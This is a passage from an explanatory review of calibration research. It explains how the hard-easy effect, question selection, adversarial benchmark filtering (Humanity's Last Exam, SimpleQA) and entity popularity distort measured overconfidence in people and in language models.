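| | Selected samples (95) | Representative samples (35) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Gap | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| Average size of gap, ignoring sign | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Slope of gap against accuracy | −0.72 | −0.53 |

People were equally confident on both kinds of question but less accurate on the selected ones, as we would expect if quiz writers favour surprising facts. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky had already offered another explanation in 1992, that representative samples show little overconfidence because they are easier. In one experiment, accuracy was 72 percent on randomly drawn comparisons of cities and 53 percent on general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect alone might explain the difference in overconfidence.

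Juslin and colleagues answered this by matching the samples for difficulty. They compared the 12 representative samples with accuracy below 0.7 to the 29 selected samples that had the same accuracies to two decimal places. Average accuracy was 0.65 in both groups, but overconfidence was 0.10 in the selected samples and still 0.05 in the representative ones. The way researchers choose questions therefore seems to affect overconfidence even when difficulty is the same, although the samples came from studies that differed in many other ways.

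The gap also fell as accuracy rose in both kinds of sample. For the representative samples, the fitted line predicts a gap of about +0.12 when people get half the questions right and −0.14 when they get them all right. Juslin and colleagues tried to remove two of the three statistical effects from 17 representative samples from their own laboratory, for which they had the raw data.

To correct for the limits of the scale, they estimated the random error in people's reports and calculated that this error alone would produce a slope of −0.22. Because accuracy was on both axes, they also used a method from Joshua Klayman and colleagues. They split each sample in two, measured accuracy on one half and the gap on the other, and then swapped the halves.

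| Correction | Slope of gap against accuracy | Share of variation in the gap that accuracy explains |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | 51% |
| Scale limits | −0.41 | 31% |
| Accuracy on both axes | −0.42 | 23% |
| Both | −0.20 | 6% |

After both corrections, the predicted gap ranges only from +0.03 when half the answers are right to −0.06 when all of them are. Juslin and colleagues say the corrections nearly eliminate the hard-easy effect.

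That claim is stronger than the data allow. The final slope has a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 0.27, which includes both zero and −0.47. The interval may be too narrow, because swapping the halves turned 17 samples into 34 data points that aren't independent. Splitting the samples also makes accuracy a noisier measure of difficulty, which flattens any real slope. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors may build up when one correction is applied on top of another. Their result is best read as evidence that a large part of the raw slope, perhaps most of it, was a statistical artifact.

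### How much of the effect is real?

Griffin and Tversky thought the effect had a psychological cause. They distinguished the strength of evidence, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation, from its weight, such as the credibility of the person who wrote it. According to the summary of their theory in Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990), people pay too much attention to strength and too little to weight. They are overconfident when a striking impression rests on little evidence and underconfident when a moderate impression rests on a lot of it. This could produce a real hard-easy effect if hard questions are mainly ones on which people have little evidence.

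Some of the evidence for this theory avoids the statistical problems above. In some experiments, people saw a sample and judged how likely a hypothesis was. They gave probabilities that were too high after small, lopsided samples and too low after large, nearly balanced ones. The correct probabilities could be calculated, so researchers didn't have to sort questions by how many people got them right. These results show a bias in how people weigh samples, but they don't establish how much of the effect in trivia questions has the same cause.

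Other psychologists, including Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell in 1996, explained the effect with a model from signal detection theory. In this model, people use cutoffs to turn a feeling of certainty into a number. Above one cutoff they say 80 percent, and above the next they say 90. When the questions get harder, they don't move the cutoffs far enough. Bjorkman, Juslin and Winman (1995), in *Reply to William R. Ferrell's paper*, objected that this only restates the effect in the model's terms. If confidence falls by less than accuracy, the model always implies that the cutoffs moved too little, but it doesn't explain why.

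Bjorkman and colleagues attributed much of the effect to researchers dividing questions into hard and easy after seeing how many people answered them correctly. In their own experiment, people compared weights and rectangles in sets of fixed difficulty.

| Set | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, easy | 0.885 | −0.118 |
| Weights, hard | 0.782 | −0.115 |
| Rectangles, easy | 0.747 | −0.145 |
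| Rectangles, hard | 0.667 | −0.119 |

People were underconfident by about the same amount on every set, so accuracy can fall without overconfidence rising. However, other experiments with perceptual comparisons have found overconfidence on hard judgements and underconfidence on easy ones.

Part of the disagreement is about what "insensitivity to difficulty" means. Merkle points out that the term can simply describe data in which mean confidence varies less than accuracy, but then it can't also explain that pattern. It can also mean that people can't tell how well they have done. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested this second meaning in 1991 and found that people estimated their number of correct answers fairly well on tests of differing difficulty, even though their confidence in single answers showed the effect. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' models lost less calibration when they estimated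 how many of ten questions they could answer.

Someone deciding whether to trust a model needs to know whether the pattern would recur with new answers to questions of the same difficulty. Chance errors in accuracy would not recur, but the part of regression that isn't measurement error would. The effect of the scale limits would also recur, because the user sees only the confidence that the model reports, including any error in it. A study of whether users can rely on stated confidence should therefore not correct for the scale limits, though a study of a model's inner uncertainty has reason to. By that standard, the relevant slope from the 2000 review is −0.42, which is probably still too shallow because of the noise from splitting the samples.

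Other evidence also suggests that part of the effect is real. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reported in 1976 that the effect still appeared when they gave separate hard and easy tests to new people, whose luck can't have decided which test counted as hard. In language models, Michael and colleagues consider regression to the mean the most parsimonious explanation. But on a test whose difficulty they calculated from life tables, the gap between confidence and accuracy rose by between 0.05 and 1.00 per unit of difficulty across eleven models. Because they calculated accuracy from the tables, luck didn't affect it, so these differences reflect how well each model adjusted its confidence.

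### Would a rational agent show the effect?

Dorst (2023) argues in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that even perfectly rational people would show some hard-easy effect. He imagines a woman who can read a coin's exact bias from its markings. The coins' chances of landing heads are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. She guesses heads for each coin and gives its chance of heads as her confidence, so she is perfectly calibrated over all the coins. But in simulated batches where 60 percent of the coins landed heads, her mean confidence was 72.7 percent, and in batches where 90 percent landed heads, it was 77 percent.

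A batch can have few heads because it contains many weakly biased coins or because the coins were unlucky. A rational person can lower her confidence when she sees weak coins, but she can't foresee bad luck. Merkle makes the same argument but concludes that the hard-easy effect can't tell psychological theories apart, while Dorst concludes that it isn't by itself evidence of irrationality. Researchers should first simulate how far a rational person would stray from calibration on their test, then check whether real people stray further.

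Dorst tried this with about 200 Americans, who each judged which of two large US cities had more people, for 20 pairs of cities.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (less than 75% of answers correct) | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| Easy (more than 75% correct) | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |

The same answers were used to sort the questions by difficulty and to score them, but each pair of cities had 20 or more answers on average, so chance can account for only a few points of the 30-point gap on the hard questions. Real people deviated from calibration substantially more than simulated rational people did, but the difference was smaller than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest.

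Adding random error to the simulated people's confidence brought the curves close to the real ones. But accuracy as low as 45 percent was almost impossible in this simulation. Only 183 of eight million simulated tests had an accuracy of 51.5 percent or less. Dorst's explanation is that evidence can be misleading about a whole subject at once. For example, San Jose has more people than San Francisco, but most Americans hear much more about San Francisco and have good reason to guess that it is larger. Simulations in which the evidence was more misleading on some tests than on others also fitted the real curves well. Dorst says he thought of applying this version only after seeing the data. A model with one setting for noise and another for misleading evidence can fit many curves, so the good fit is weak support for the claim that people are rational.

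*Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (Dorst 2020), an earlier draft, gives a simpler case of rational miscalibration. An urn holds 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails. Someone draws one coin and will toss it 100 times. The right confidence in heads is 60 percent for each toss, but the coin will land heads either every time or never, so the gap between confidence and the share of heads will be −0.4 or +0.6. Benchmark questions can be linked in the same way. If a model has one false belief about a tax rule, it may fail all 50 questions that depend on the rule. Those 50 failures provide little more evidence about its calibration than a single failure would.

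The draft also extends the argument from hard questions to weak answerers. In the Dunning-Kruger effect, people who do badly on a test overestimate their results more than people who do well. Ranking people by score puts the unlucky ones near the bottom, and they couldn't have allowed for their bad luck when they estimated their results. The same thing happens when researchers rank language models by accuracy on a benchmark and then report, from the same answers, that weaker models are more overconfident.

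A model's confidence can be unsafe to rely on even when the model is blameless. Suppose a model is 70 percent sure of every answer, and it is right on 90 percent of one half of the questions and 50 percent of the other half. It is perfectly calibrated overall, and if it has no information that distinguishes the two halves, 70 percent is also the rational confidence. But on questions like those in the harder half, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.2. If other models' failures identify those questions, a user should discount the model's confidence on them, even if Dorst's argument shows that the model isn't irrational.

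### How noisy labels hide a real decline

Using the same answers to estimate difficulty and to measure calibration can make calibration seem to decline on harder questions when it doesn't. Difficulty labels that are merely inaccurate make a real decline look smaller, as in the earlier example of high school and college labels. Suppose a model's gap is 0.30 on hard questions and 0 on easy ones, with equal numbers of each, and 30 percent of the questions in each group have the wrong label. The gap among questions labelled hard is then 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.21. Among those labelled easy, it is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0, or 0.09. The measured difference is therefore 0.12 instead of 0.30.

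If a share $m_h$ of the stratum labelled hard is really easy, and a share $m_e$ of the stratum labelled easy is really hard, then

$$\text{observed difference} = (1 - m_h - m_e) \times \text{true difference}.$$

When both shares reach one half, the labels carry no information and the difference is zero.

An error rate of 30 percent isn't unusual. Semantic entropy, for example, misplaces about a third of questions, so using it as the proxy to split them would cut the difference from 0.30 to 0.10. Small studies can miss a difference of that size. With 100 questions in each stratum and a typical spread of right and wrong answers, the difference between two gaps has a standard error of about 0.06. A difference of 0.30 is nearly five standard errors from zero, but a difference of 0.12 is slightly less than two. To detect the smaller difference as reliably, the researcher would need about six times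 as many questions.

The two errors can also occur together. If a researcher sorts questions by a few of the focal model's own answers and then scores those same answers, luck exaggerates the decline, while mislabelled questions shrink any real decline. The measured decline can therefore be too large or too small, and the graph doesn't show which.

### Leaving out the focal model and its relatives

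The basic remedy is held-out difficulty, an estimate that does not use any of the focal model's answers on which the study scores calibration. Bao and colleagues, for example, based their difficulty scores on the other seven models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) did the same with four models in total, so a question's difficulty score could take only four values, depending on whether none, one, two or three of the other models had solved it.

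The study tested a method called XCONF, which estimates a model's confidence from the record of its earlier attempts at other tasks. The researchers wanted to know whether the method worked only by recognising hard questions. They measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, first over all pairs of answers and then only over pairs with the same difficulty score. The method's lead over the model's own stated confidence fell from 0.08 to 0.05. The researchers attribute the remaining lead to knowledge of what is hard for this particular model, which other models' results can't supply.

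That may be right, but a difficulty score based on three models is as coarse as one based on the three people who tried each Dutch puzzle. Questions with the same score can differ a lot in difficulty, so some of the remaining 0.05 lead could come from ordinary difficulty that the score doesn't capture.

Close relatives of the focal model should also be left out of the pool. Suppose the pool has ten other models, each right on 70 percent of questions, and no question is harder in general than another. Nine are unrelated to the focal model. The tenth is a fine-tuned version of it, and the correctness of the two models' answers has a correlation of 0.6. On average, the focal model's accuracy falls by 6 points for every 10-point drop in the solve rate. It would fall by 10 points if the focal model's own answer replaced its relative's. One close relative in ten can therefore produce more than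 half the effect of including the focal model itself, because the strata partly sort questions by mistakes the two models share.

Leaving out one model at a time gives each focal model its own difficulty scale, and the weakest model's scale is always based on stronger models. The "hard" stratum can therefore contain different questions for different models. To compare models, it is better to estimate difficulty once, from a separate pool that includes none of the models under study or their relatives.

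A question's held-out difficulty can also differ from its difficulty for the focal model. Bao and colleagues stress that a model can be highly confident on a problem that most of the reference population fails. The model is overconfident only if it gets such problems wrong more often than its confidence implies.

### Splitting samples and correcting for error

Researchers who want to know how calibration changes with a question's difficulty for the focal model itself have to use that model's answers. They can sample ten answers to each question, use five to sort the questions into difficulty groups, and score the other five. Swapping the two sets and averaging the results uses all the data. This method gives an expected gap of zero in every group in the example that opened this section.

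But the method works only if the model's answers vary. A model that is 70 percent sure of every answer, and always gives the same answer to the same question, will get all ten samples right on some questions and all ten wrong on others. Sorting by the first five then separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the second five reproduce the same gaps of −0.3 and +0.7. New samples remove the effect of chance variation between samples, but not the effect of which facts the model happened to learn. Many models give nearly the same answer each time to factual questions, so a split-sample result on trivia needs to be checked against difficulty estimates from other models.

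Once difficulty and calibration come from separate answers, researchers can correct for the remaining noise in the difficulty scores. The simplest correction divides the observed slope by the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between questions. To estimate the reliability, researchers can split the pool of models in half and correlate the difficulty scores from the two halves. If the correlation is $r$, the reliability of the scores from the whole pool is about $2r/(1+r)$.

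For the two sets of mathematics problems that Bao and colleagues used, the half-pool correlations imply reliabilities of roughly 0.90 and 0.63. Correcting for reliability would raise an observed slope of 0.20 to 0.22 on the first set and 0.32 on the second. Comparing the two sets without this correction could easily show a difference where there was none.

The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor as the slope, so it can't make up for a study being too small. It also corrects too little if the two halves of the pool share mistakes, since shared mistakes raise the correlation between the halves without making the scores more accurate. If the scored answers were also used to estimate difficulty, the correction will enlarge the false part of the slope along with any real part, so researchers should first separate the answers used to estimate difficulty from the answers being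 scored.

If a published study used the same answers to estimate difficulty and to measure calibration, readers can adapt Dorst's simulations to check it, provided the study released its data. Readers treat the model's confidence in each answer as the true chance that it is right, and use those chances to generate artificial right and wrong answers. They then run these through the study's whole procedure, including the sorting by difficulty, and repeat both steps a thousand times. The average result is the decline a perfectly calibrated model would have shown, so only a larger decline is evidence of miscalibration. In the five-sample example, the simulation reproduces the whole range from +0.7 to −0.3.

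## Choosing questions without building in overconfidence

A study that measures difficulty and calibration on separate answers can still find overconfidence caused by how its questions were chosen. People who write tests rarely pick questions at random, and the questions they favour tend to mislead well-informed people.

### Chosen questions and random questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, explained how the choice of questions can make people look overconfident. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger and knows neither population. She looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. When only one of two large West German cities had such a team, it was the larger city in 91 percent of cases. If she has absorbed this pattern, she will be about 91 percent confident and, over all such pairs,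 right about 91 percent of the time. But quiz writers prefer pairs from the other 9 percent, where the cue points to the wrong city. They are likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, and unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome.

In the first experiment, 80 students at the University of Konstanz answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and 300 questions about city populations. The researchers drew 25 of West Germany's 65 largest cities at random and asked about every possible pair. The second experiment had 97 new participants and a new draw of 21 cities.

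| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
| Experiment 1, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points |

Changing the questions had a far larger effect than warning people about overconfidence or offering them a prize. The warning, given to half of the first group, made no detectable difference to their confidence, and the prize raised confidence slightly.

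The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty. To control for subject, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 city questions that people had found exactly as hard as the 50 general-knowledge questions. Overconfidence returned, so the subject wasn't the cause. But this comparison can't separate selection from difficulty, because picking the city pairs that people got wrong also selects misleading ones. The 2000 review by Juslin and colleagues gives better evidence that selection matters. It found more overconfidence in selected samples than in random samples of equal difficulty.

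People also estimated how many of the 50 questions in each set they had answered correctly. They estimated about 25 on the general-knowledge questions and got 26 right. On the city questions, they estimated about 27 and got 36 right. Gigerenzer and colleagues think people expected the usual tricky quiz, but perhaps people just guess that they got about half right. Either way, the estimates barely changed between the two sets, so the accurate estimate on the general-knowledge set is weak evidence that people can tell how hard a test is.

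### Filters that keep what models get wrong

Some benchmark designers now use adversarial filtering, keeping only questions that existing models fail. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI.

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), writers tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it, and on two more OpenAI models if it had no image. A question with a written answer passed the filter only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if no more than one model got it right. Over 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for expert review. The writers were competing for $500,000 in prizes, which gave them a good reason to look for the models' weak points.

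SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, has a looser filter. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had each question writer read four OpenAI models' answers to a question and keep it only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5 to let slightly easier questions through.

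### What a filter does to a calibrated model

For example, a new model might answer 100 questions with 80 percent confidence in each answer and get 80 right. Suppose the benchmark keeps only the questions that an older model fails, which are 90 percent of those the new model gets wrong and 30 percent of those it gets right. That leaves 18 of the 20 wrong answers and 24 of the 80 right ones, so the new model's accuracy on the remaining 42 questions is 57 percent. Its confidence is still 80 percent, which gives a calibration gap of +23 points.

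On the 58 rejected questions, the same model is right 56 times, or 97 percent, a gap of −17 points. The filter has split a perfectly calibrated set into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, and the benchmark's designers publish only the overconfident part.

In general, if the filter model fails a share $f_w$ of the new model's wrong answers and $f_r$ of its right ones, then at confidence $p$ a calibrated model's accuracy on the kept questions is

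$$\frac{p f_r}{p f_r + (1-p) f_w} .$$

The filter divides the odds of a right answer by $f_w/f_r$, which is 3 in the example. If the two failure rates are equal, accuracy stays at 80 percent no matter how many questions the filter removes.

The results depend heavily on the rule for combining several filter models. The table uses four filter models with the failure rates above and assumes that their failures are independent of one another, both among the questions the new model answers correctly and among those it answers incorrectly.

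| A question survives if | Right answers kept (of 80) | Wrong answers kept (of 20) | New model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no filter | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| One given model fails | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| At least one of four fails | 61 | 20 | 75% |
| All four fail | 0.6 | 13 | 5% |

SimpleQA's rule is like the one in the third row, and HLE's is close to the one in the fourth. Real models share many mistakes, which would bring the figures in both rows closer to 57 percent.

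Errors shared by the filter model and a new model don't by themselves harm the new model's calibration. Suppose the new model is 50 percent confident on 100 questions and gets 50 right, and is 90 percent confident on another 100 and gets 90 right. The filter model fails 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second, but within each group it fails equally often whether the new model is right or wrong. Overall, the filter model fails 77 percent of the questions the new model gets wrong and 39 percent of those the new model gets right. Keeping only the questions the filter model fails lowers the new model's accuracy from 70 to 54 percent, but its mean confidence falls by the same amount, because most of the remaining questions are ones on which it was unsure. Filtering makes a calibrated model overconfident when, among questions on which that model is equally confident, the filter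 model fails more often on those the calibrated model gets wrong than on those it gets right.

### Calibration errors on filtered benchmarks

Phan and colleagues measured calibration on HLE with a root-mean-square (RMS) error. This is like ECE, but it squares the difference in each bin before averaging and takes the square root at the end. These were the first results, from early 2025, with the last two models tested only on questions without images:

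| Model | In the filter? | Accuracy | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% | 80 |

Phan and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise questions beyond their abilities. This is hard to accept as it stands for the first four models, because the benchmark contains almost nothing that they got right when the writers tested the questions. Even a well-calibrated model would have looked badly overconfident under those conditions. GPT-4o's figures imply that its confidence averaged between 82 and 92 percent. That may have been far too high for the unfiltered questions as well, but the published results don't show whether it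 was, and at least one filter model presumably found the answer on most of the 70,000 attempts.

The other four models did almost as badly. Either the questions are very hard for any model of that period, or these models share the filter models' mistakes. Only results on the rejected questions could show how much each explanation contributes.

When accuracy is close to zero, calibration error mostly measures the model's confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always answers incorrectly has a calibration error of zero if it gives each answer 0 percent confidence.

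Newer models have much lower calibration errors. In April 2025, Han reported a clear improvement for two models in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (2025). In late November 2026, the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* had an accuracy of 54.8 percent and a calibration error of 39. But calibration error can fall this far without any drop in confidence. If a model's confidence stays at 90 percent while its accuracy rises from 5 to 55 percent, the gap between them falls from 85 points to 35. The top entry's figures are compatible with a mean confidence as high as 94 percent.

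The next two entries are more informative because their accuracies are almost identical, at 46.5 and 46.4 percent, while their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The second-placed model's confidence can't have averaged more than about 67 percent, so it was much less confident than the early models. The third-placed model appears to be Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, since the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the same two figures for it. Both models were tested on questions that had been through the same filter, so most of the 31-point difference probably comes from the models themselves. Comparisons between models on a filtered benchmark can therefore be useful even when the size of each error isn't, provided none of the models was part of the filter.

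Comparisons between versions of the benchmark are riskier. Scale Labs reports that the September 2026 update of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised version, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If "easy" means easy for recent models, the update again filtered questions by model performance.

On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was consistently too high. When they instead measured confidence by how often 100 sampled answers agreed, o1-preview was roughly calibrated. If filtering the questions lowered o1-preview's accuracy at each level of confidence, it would be underconfident by the same measure on unfiltered questions.

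The researchers checked whether their filter had produced questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 percent correctly, compared with GPT-4o's 38.2 percent, although it declined to answer far more often. This is good evidence that the questions are hard for other models too. It doesn't show that the filter left calibration unaffected, because a filter built on one company's models can distort results for another's if their models share errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed duplicates and wrong labels and rebalanced the topics, but these changes can't undo the original selection because its 1,000 questions still come from the filtered set.

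### Why an easy benchmark and a hard one don't make a scale

Many researchers study difficulty by combining an old, easy benchmark with a new, hard one. Suppose the easy one is unfiltered, and a model is 90 percent confident and 90 percent accurate on it. On the candidate questions for the hard benchmark, the model is 70 percent confident and 70 percent accurate. A filter with the failure rates above then cuts its accuracy on the hard benchmark to 44 percent. The researchers will report that the gap between confidence and accuracy rises from 0 to 26 points with difficulty, although the model was calibrated on both sets before the filter. Giving every question a held-out difficulty score won't help, because the easy benchmark is still unfiltered and the rejected hard questions are still missing.

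Gigerenzer and colleagues predicted that the hard-easy effect would vanish if researchers drew the hard and easy questions in the same way, and would reverse if the hard questions were random and the easy ones were chosen to be tricky. They found such a reversal in a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates, where people got fewer basketball predictions right than general-knowledge questions but were less overconfident about the basketball. The basketball questions could not have been chosen to be tricky, because nobody can select games for surprising results before they are played. The study already existed, so it is weaker support than a new test would be. The prediction that the effect would vanish also looks too strong, since the 2000 review found some hard-easy effect within random samples.

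Selection can also affect measured calibration on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, chosen partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a leading model's failure would be surprising. If the designers favoured prompts that models were known to fail, a model could look overconfident on these easy questions, which could hide a real decline in its calibration on harder ones.

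### Better ways to draw the questions

The cleanest solution is to use one sampling rule for every level of difficulty. The researcher defines a population of questions, draws from it without looking at any model's answers, and measures difficulty afterwards. If hard questions are rare, she can draw more of them, as long as she uses the same rule within each level and records each question's chance of selection. Pairs of cities suit this method because a complete list exists. However, the 300 possible pairs of 25 cities provide less information than 300 independent questions, because one misleading city affects 24 of them. Nobody has a list of all expert-level questions, but a researcher can use a complete archive of past exams, or pay experts to write questions without showing them how models perform.

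Designers who want a filter can keep a random sample of the rejected questions and weight it to represent all the rejects. Suppose a filter keeps 420 of 1,000 candidates like those in the first example, and the new model gets 240 of them right. The designers also keep a random tenth of the 580 rejects, and the model gets about 56 of those 58 questions right. Counting each sampled reject ten times gives an accuracy of (240 + 560)/1,000, the original 80 percent. Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, and by a standard formula these 478 questions are only about as informative as 161 drawn at random. The sampled rejects also need the same expert review as the other questions. For HLE, keeping 5 percent of the failed attempts would have added nearly 3,000 questions to review.

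At a minimum, designers should report which models they used as a filter, what counted as a failure, how many questions they rejected, and whether writers could revise a question and try again. Li and Huang (2026), in *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules*, do most of this for a benchmark on Bazi, a Chinese system of fortune-telling. They removed 508 of 3,000 questions, including 477 that all six of their models had answered correctly, and released the original set with a list of the deletions. They warn that the final set is not an independent test of those six models. Judging by their counts, the filter lowered the accuracy of the best model, Kimi-K3, from about 79 percent to 75.6 percent. A calibration study could use the same kind of records to find how much of the gap between confidence and accuracy came from the deletions.

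If the rejected questions are lost, researchers can still estimate the size of the effect. They can run the old filter models and the focal model on an unfiltered benchmark, delete every question the filter would have rejected, and see how much the focal model's gap grows. The increase may differ on harder questions, but a large one would be a clear warning that filtering may have inflated the original gap.

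### The case for filtered questions

Filtered sets are a good way to find errors. In the first example, the filter kept 18 of the new model's 20 mistakes while discarding more than half of the questions. A model that gets 98 percent of a random sample right makes only about 20 mistakes in 1,000 questions, too few to study in detail. Users also most need warnings about the mistakes that a filter keeps, because asking another model is unlikely to expose them.

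For some users, the filtered figure is the right one. Suppose a programmer takes a problem to an expensive model only after a cheaper one has produced code that doesn't run. This filters her questions much as the older model did in the example. When the expensive model gives a confidence of 80 percent, she should expect it to be right about 57 percent of the time, even if it is perfectly calibrated on all users' questions taken together.

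## Separating difficulty from familiarity

Even in a random sample of questions, the ones most answerers miss usually concern facts that few people write about, so comparing easy questions with hard ones also compares familiar topics with obscure ones. If a model is better calibrated on one group, either difficulty or familiarity could be the reason.

### How to measure familiarity

Few companies publish their training data, so researchers mostly use proxies for how often an entity appears in it. The easiest proxy is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared page views with the probability that 22 open models gave to each entity's name. The correlations averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views are a decent but noisy proxy. Another quick measure is the number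 of Wikipedia language editions with an article on the entity.

Both measures describe one entity at a time. A co-occurrence count measures how often two entities appear together, such as the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both a film and its director.

For a few models, researchers can search the training text. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on Dolma, a public corpus, and *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) used an existing public index of Dolma to look for texts that influenced the models' stated confidence. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) estimates how often a fact appeared in a model's training data by counting single sentences likely to express it. Such counts predict recall well. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the chance that OLMo recalled a fact rose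 roughly in line with the logarithm of its frequency, even early in training. For other models, Dolma can only approximate the training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) used Dolma counts for Llama and Qwen models without knowing how much their training data overlapped with Dolma.

A researcher needs these measures for the question, the correct answer and the answer the model gives. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The mistake is explained by how often Obama and Chicago appear together in text, which is very often because he lived and worked there. The counts for Obama alone and for Obama with Honolulu, the correct answer, don't explain it, because both are high. Mallen and colleagues (2023) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) showed that models recall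 popular facts better, but overconfidence also depends on the wrong answers that compete with those facts.

### Popular wrong answers

*Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studied those wrong answers. It asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and where 13,309 basketball players were born. It measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. Accuracy ranged from 94 percent for ChatGPT on films to 4 percent for one of the Qwen models on basketball players, but every model's mean confidence was at least 60 percent on every set.

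The table describes wrong answers only. Its second column gives the range over the five open models. The other columns give partial correlations with confidence, each holding the other two popularity measures fixed. They cover all six models for films and songs, and three for basketball.

| Set | Wrong answer more popular than the truth | Co-occurrence of question and answer given | Popularity of answer given | Popularity of question's subject |
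|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 48–64% | 0.18 to 0.50 | −0.11 to 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Songs | 44–60% | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.01 to 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.11 |
| Basketball | 69–79% | −0.10 to 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the correct answer or more strongly linked to the question. For films and songs, the evidence on popularity is weak. The wrong answer was more popular than the correct one roughly half the time, as would be expected if it were picked at random from the same pool as the correct answers. The directors ChatGPT wrongly named were much more obscure than the correct ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21. Only the basketball result is clearly above chance, and there the models kept naming the same big cities.

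The link between co-occurrence and confidence is firmer. On films and songs, all six models were more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned it alongside the question's subject. This effect did not appear on basketball. Ni and colleagues suggest that articles mention players and cities together too rarely for the counts to differ much, and the median count was indeed only one or two articles. They left three Qwen models out of the basketball correlations because those models got so few answers right. This is an odd reason, because the analysis uses wrong answers and each of those models gave more than 12,000.

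When Ni and colleagues compared answers given with similar confidence, the correct ones nearly always had higher co-occurrence counts than the wrong ones, by 10 to 16 articles on average for films. Strong links between question and answer come with higher confidence, but with an even larger gain in accuracy. At a given level of confidence, models were therefore more overconfident when the links were weak, so familiarity alone is not a reason to distrust an answer. Ni and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations and don't establish that popularity causes overconfidence.

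Cheang and colleagues got closer to a cause by asking Llama 3 (8B) and Mistral (7B) to complete 12,293 facts, then blocking the flow of information inside each model from the subject's name to the answer. They called a wrong answer "associated" if this changed the model's output a lot, because that meant the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. The results for Llama depended heavily on how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

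| Subject's page views | Correct | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

The answer's probability separated correct answers from unassociated errors well, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored 0.49 for associated errors. So obscure subjects mostly produce errors that can be detected from the model's probabilities, while famous subjects produce many of the errors that can't. Famous subjects also produce many more correct answers, though. Excluding unassociated errors, about 21% of answers about the most viewed subjects were wrong, compared with about 17% for the least viewed, so a confident answer about a famous subject wasn't clearly less reliable than one about an obscure subject.

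### An experiment on popular options

Abdallah and colleagues directly varied the popularity of the wrong options. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 questions from four existing sets. The versions of each question have the same correct answer but different wrong options. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers per question, and a fixed rule chose three of them for each version by page views. In the "popular trap" version, all three are more popular than the correct answer.

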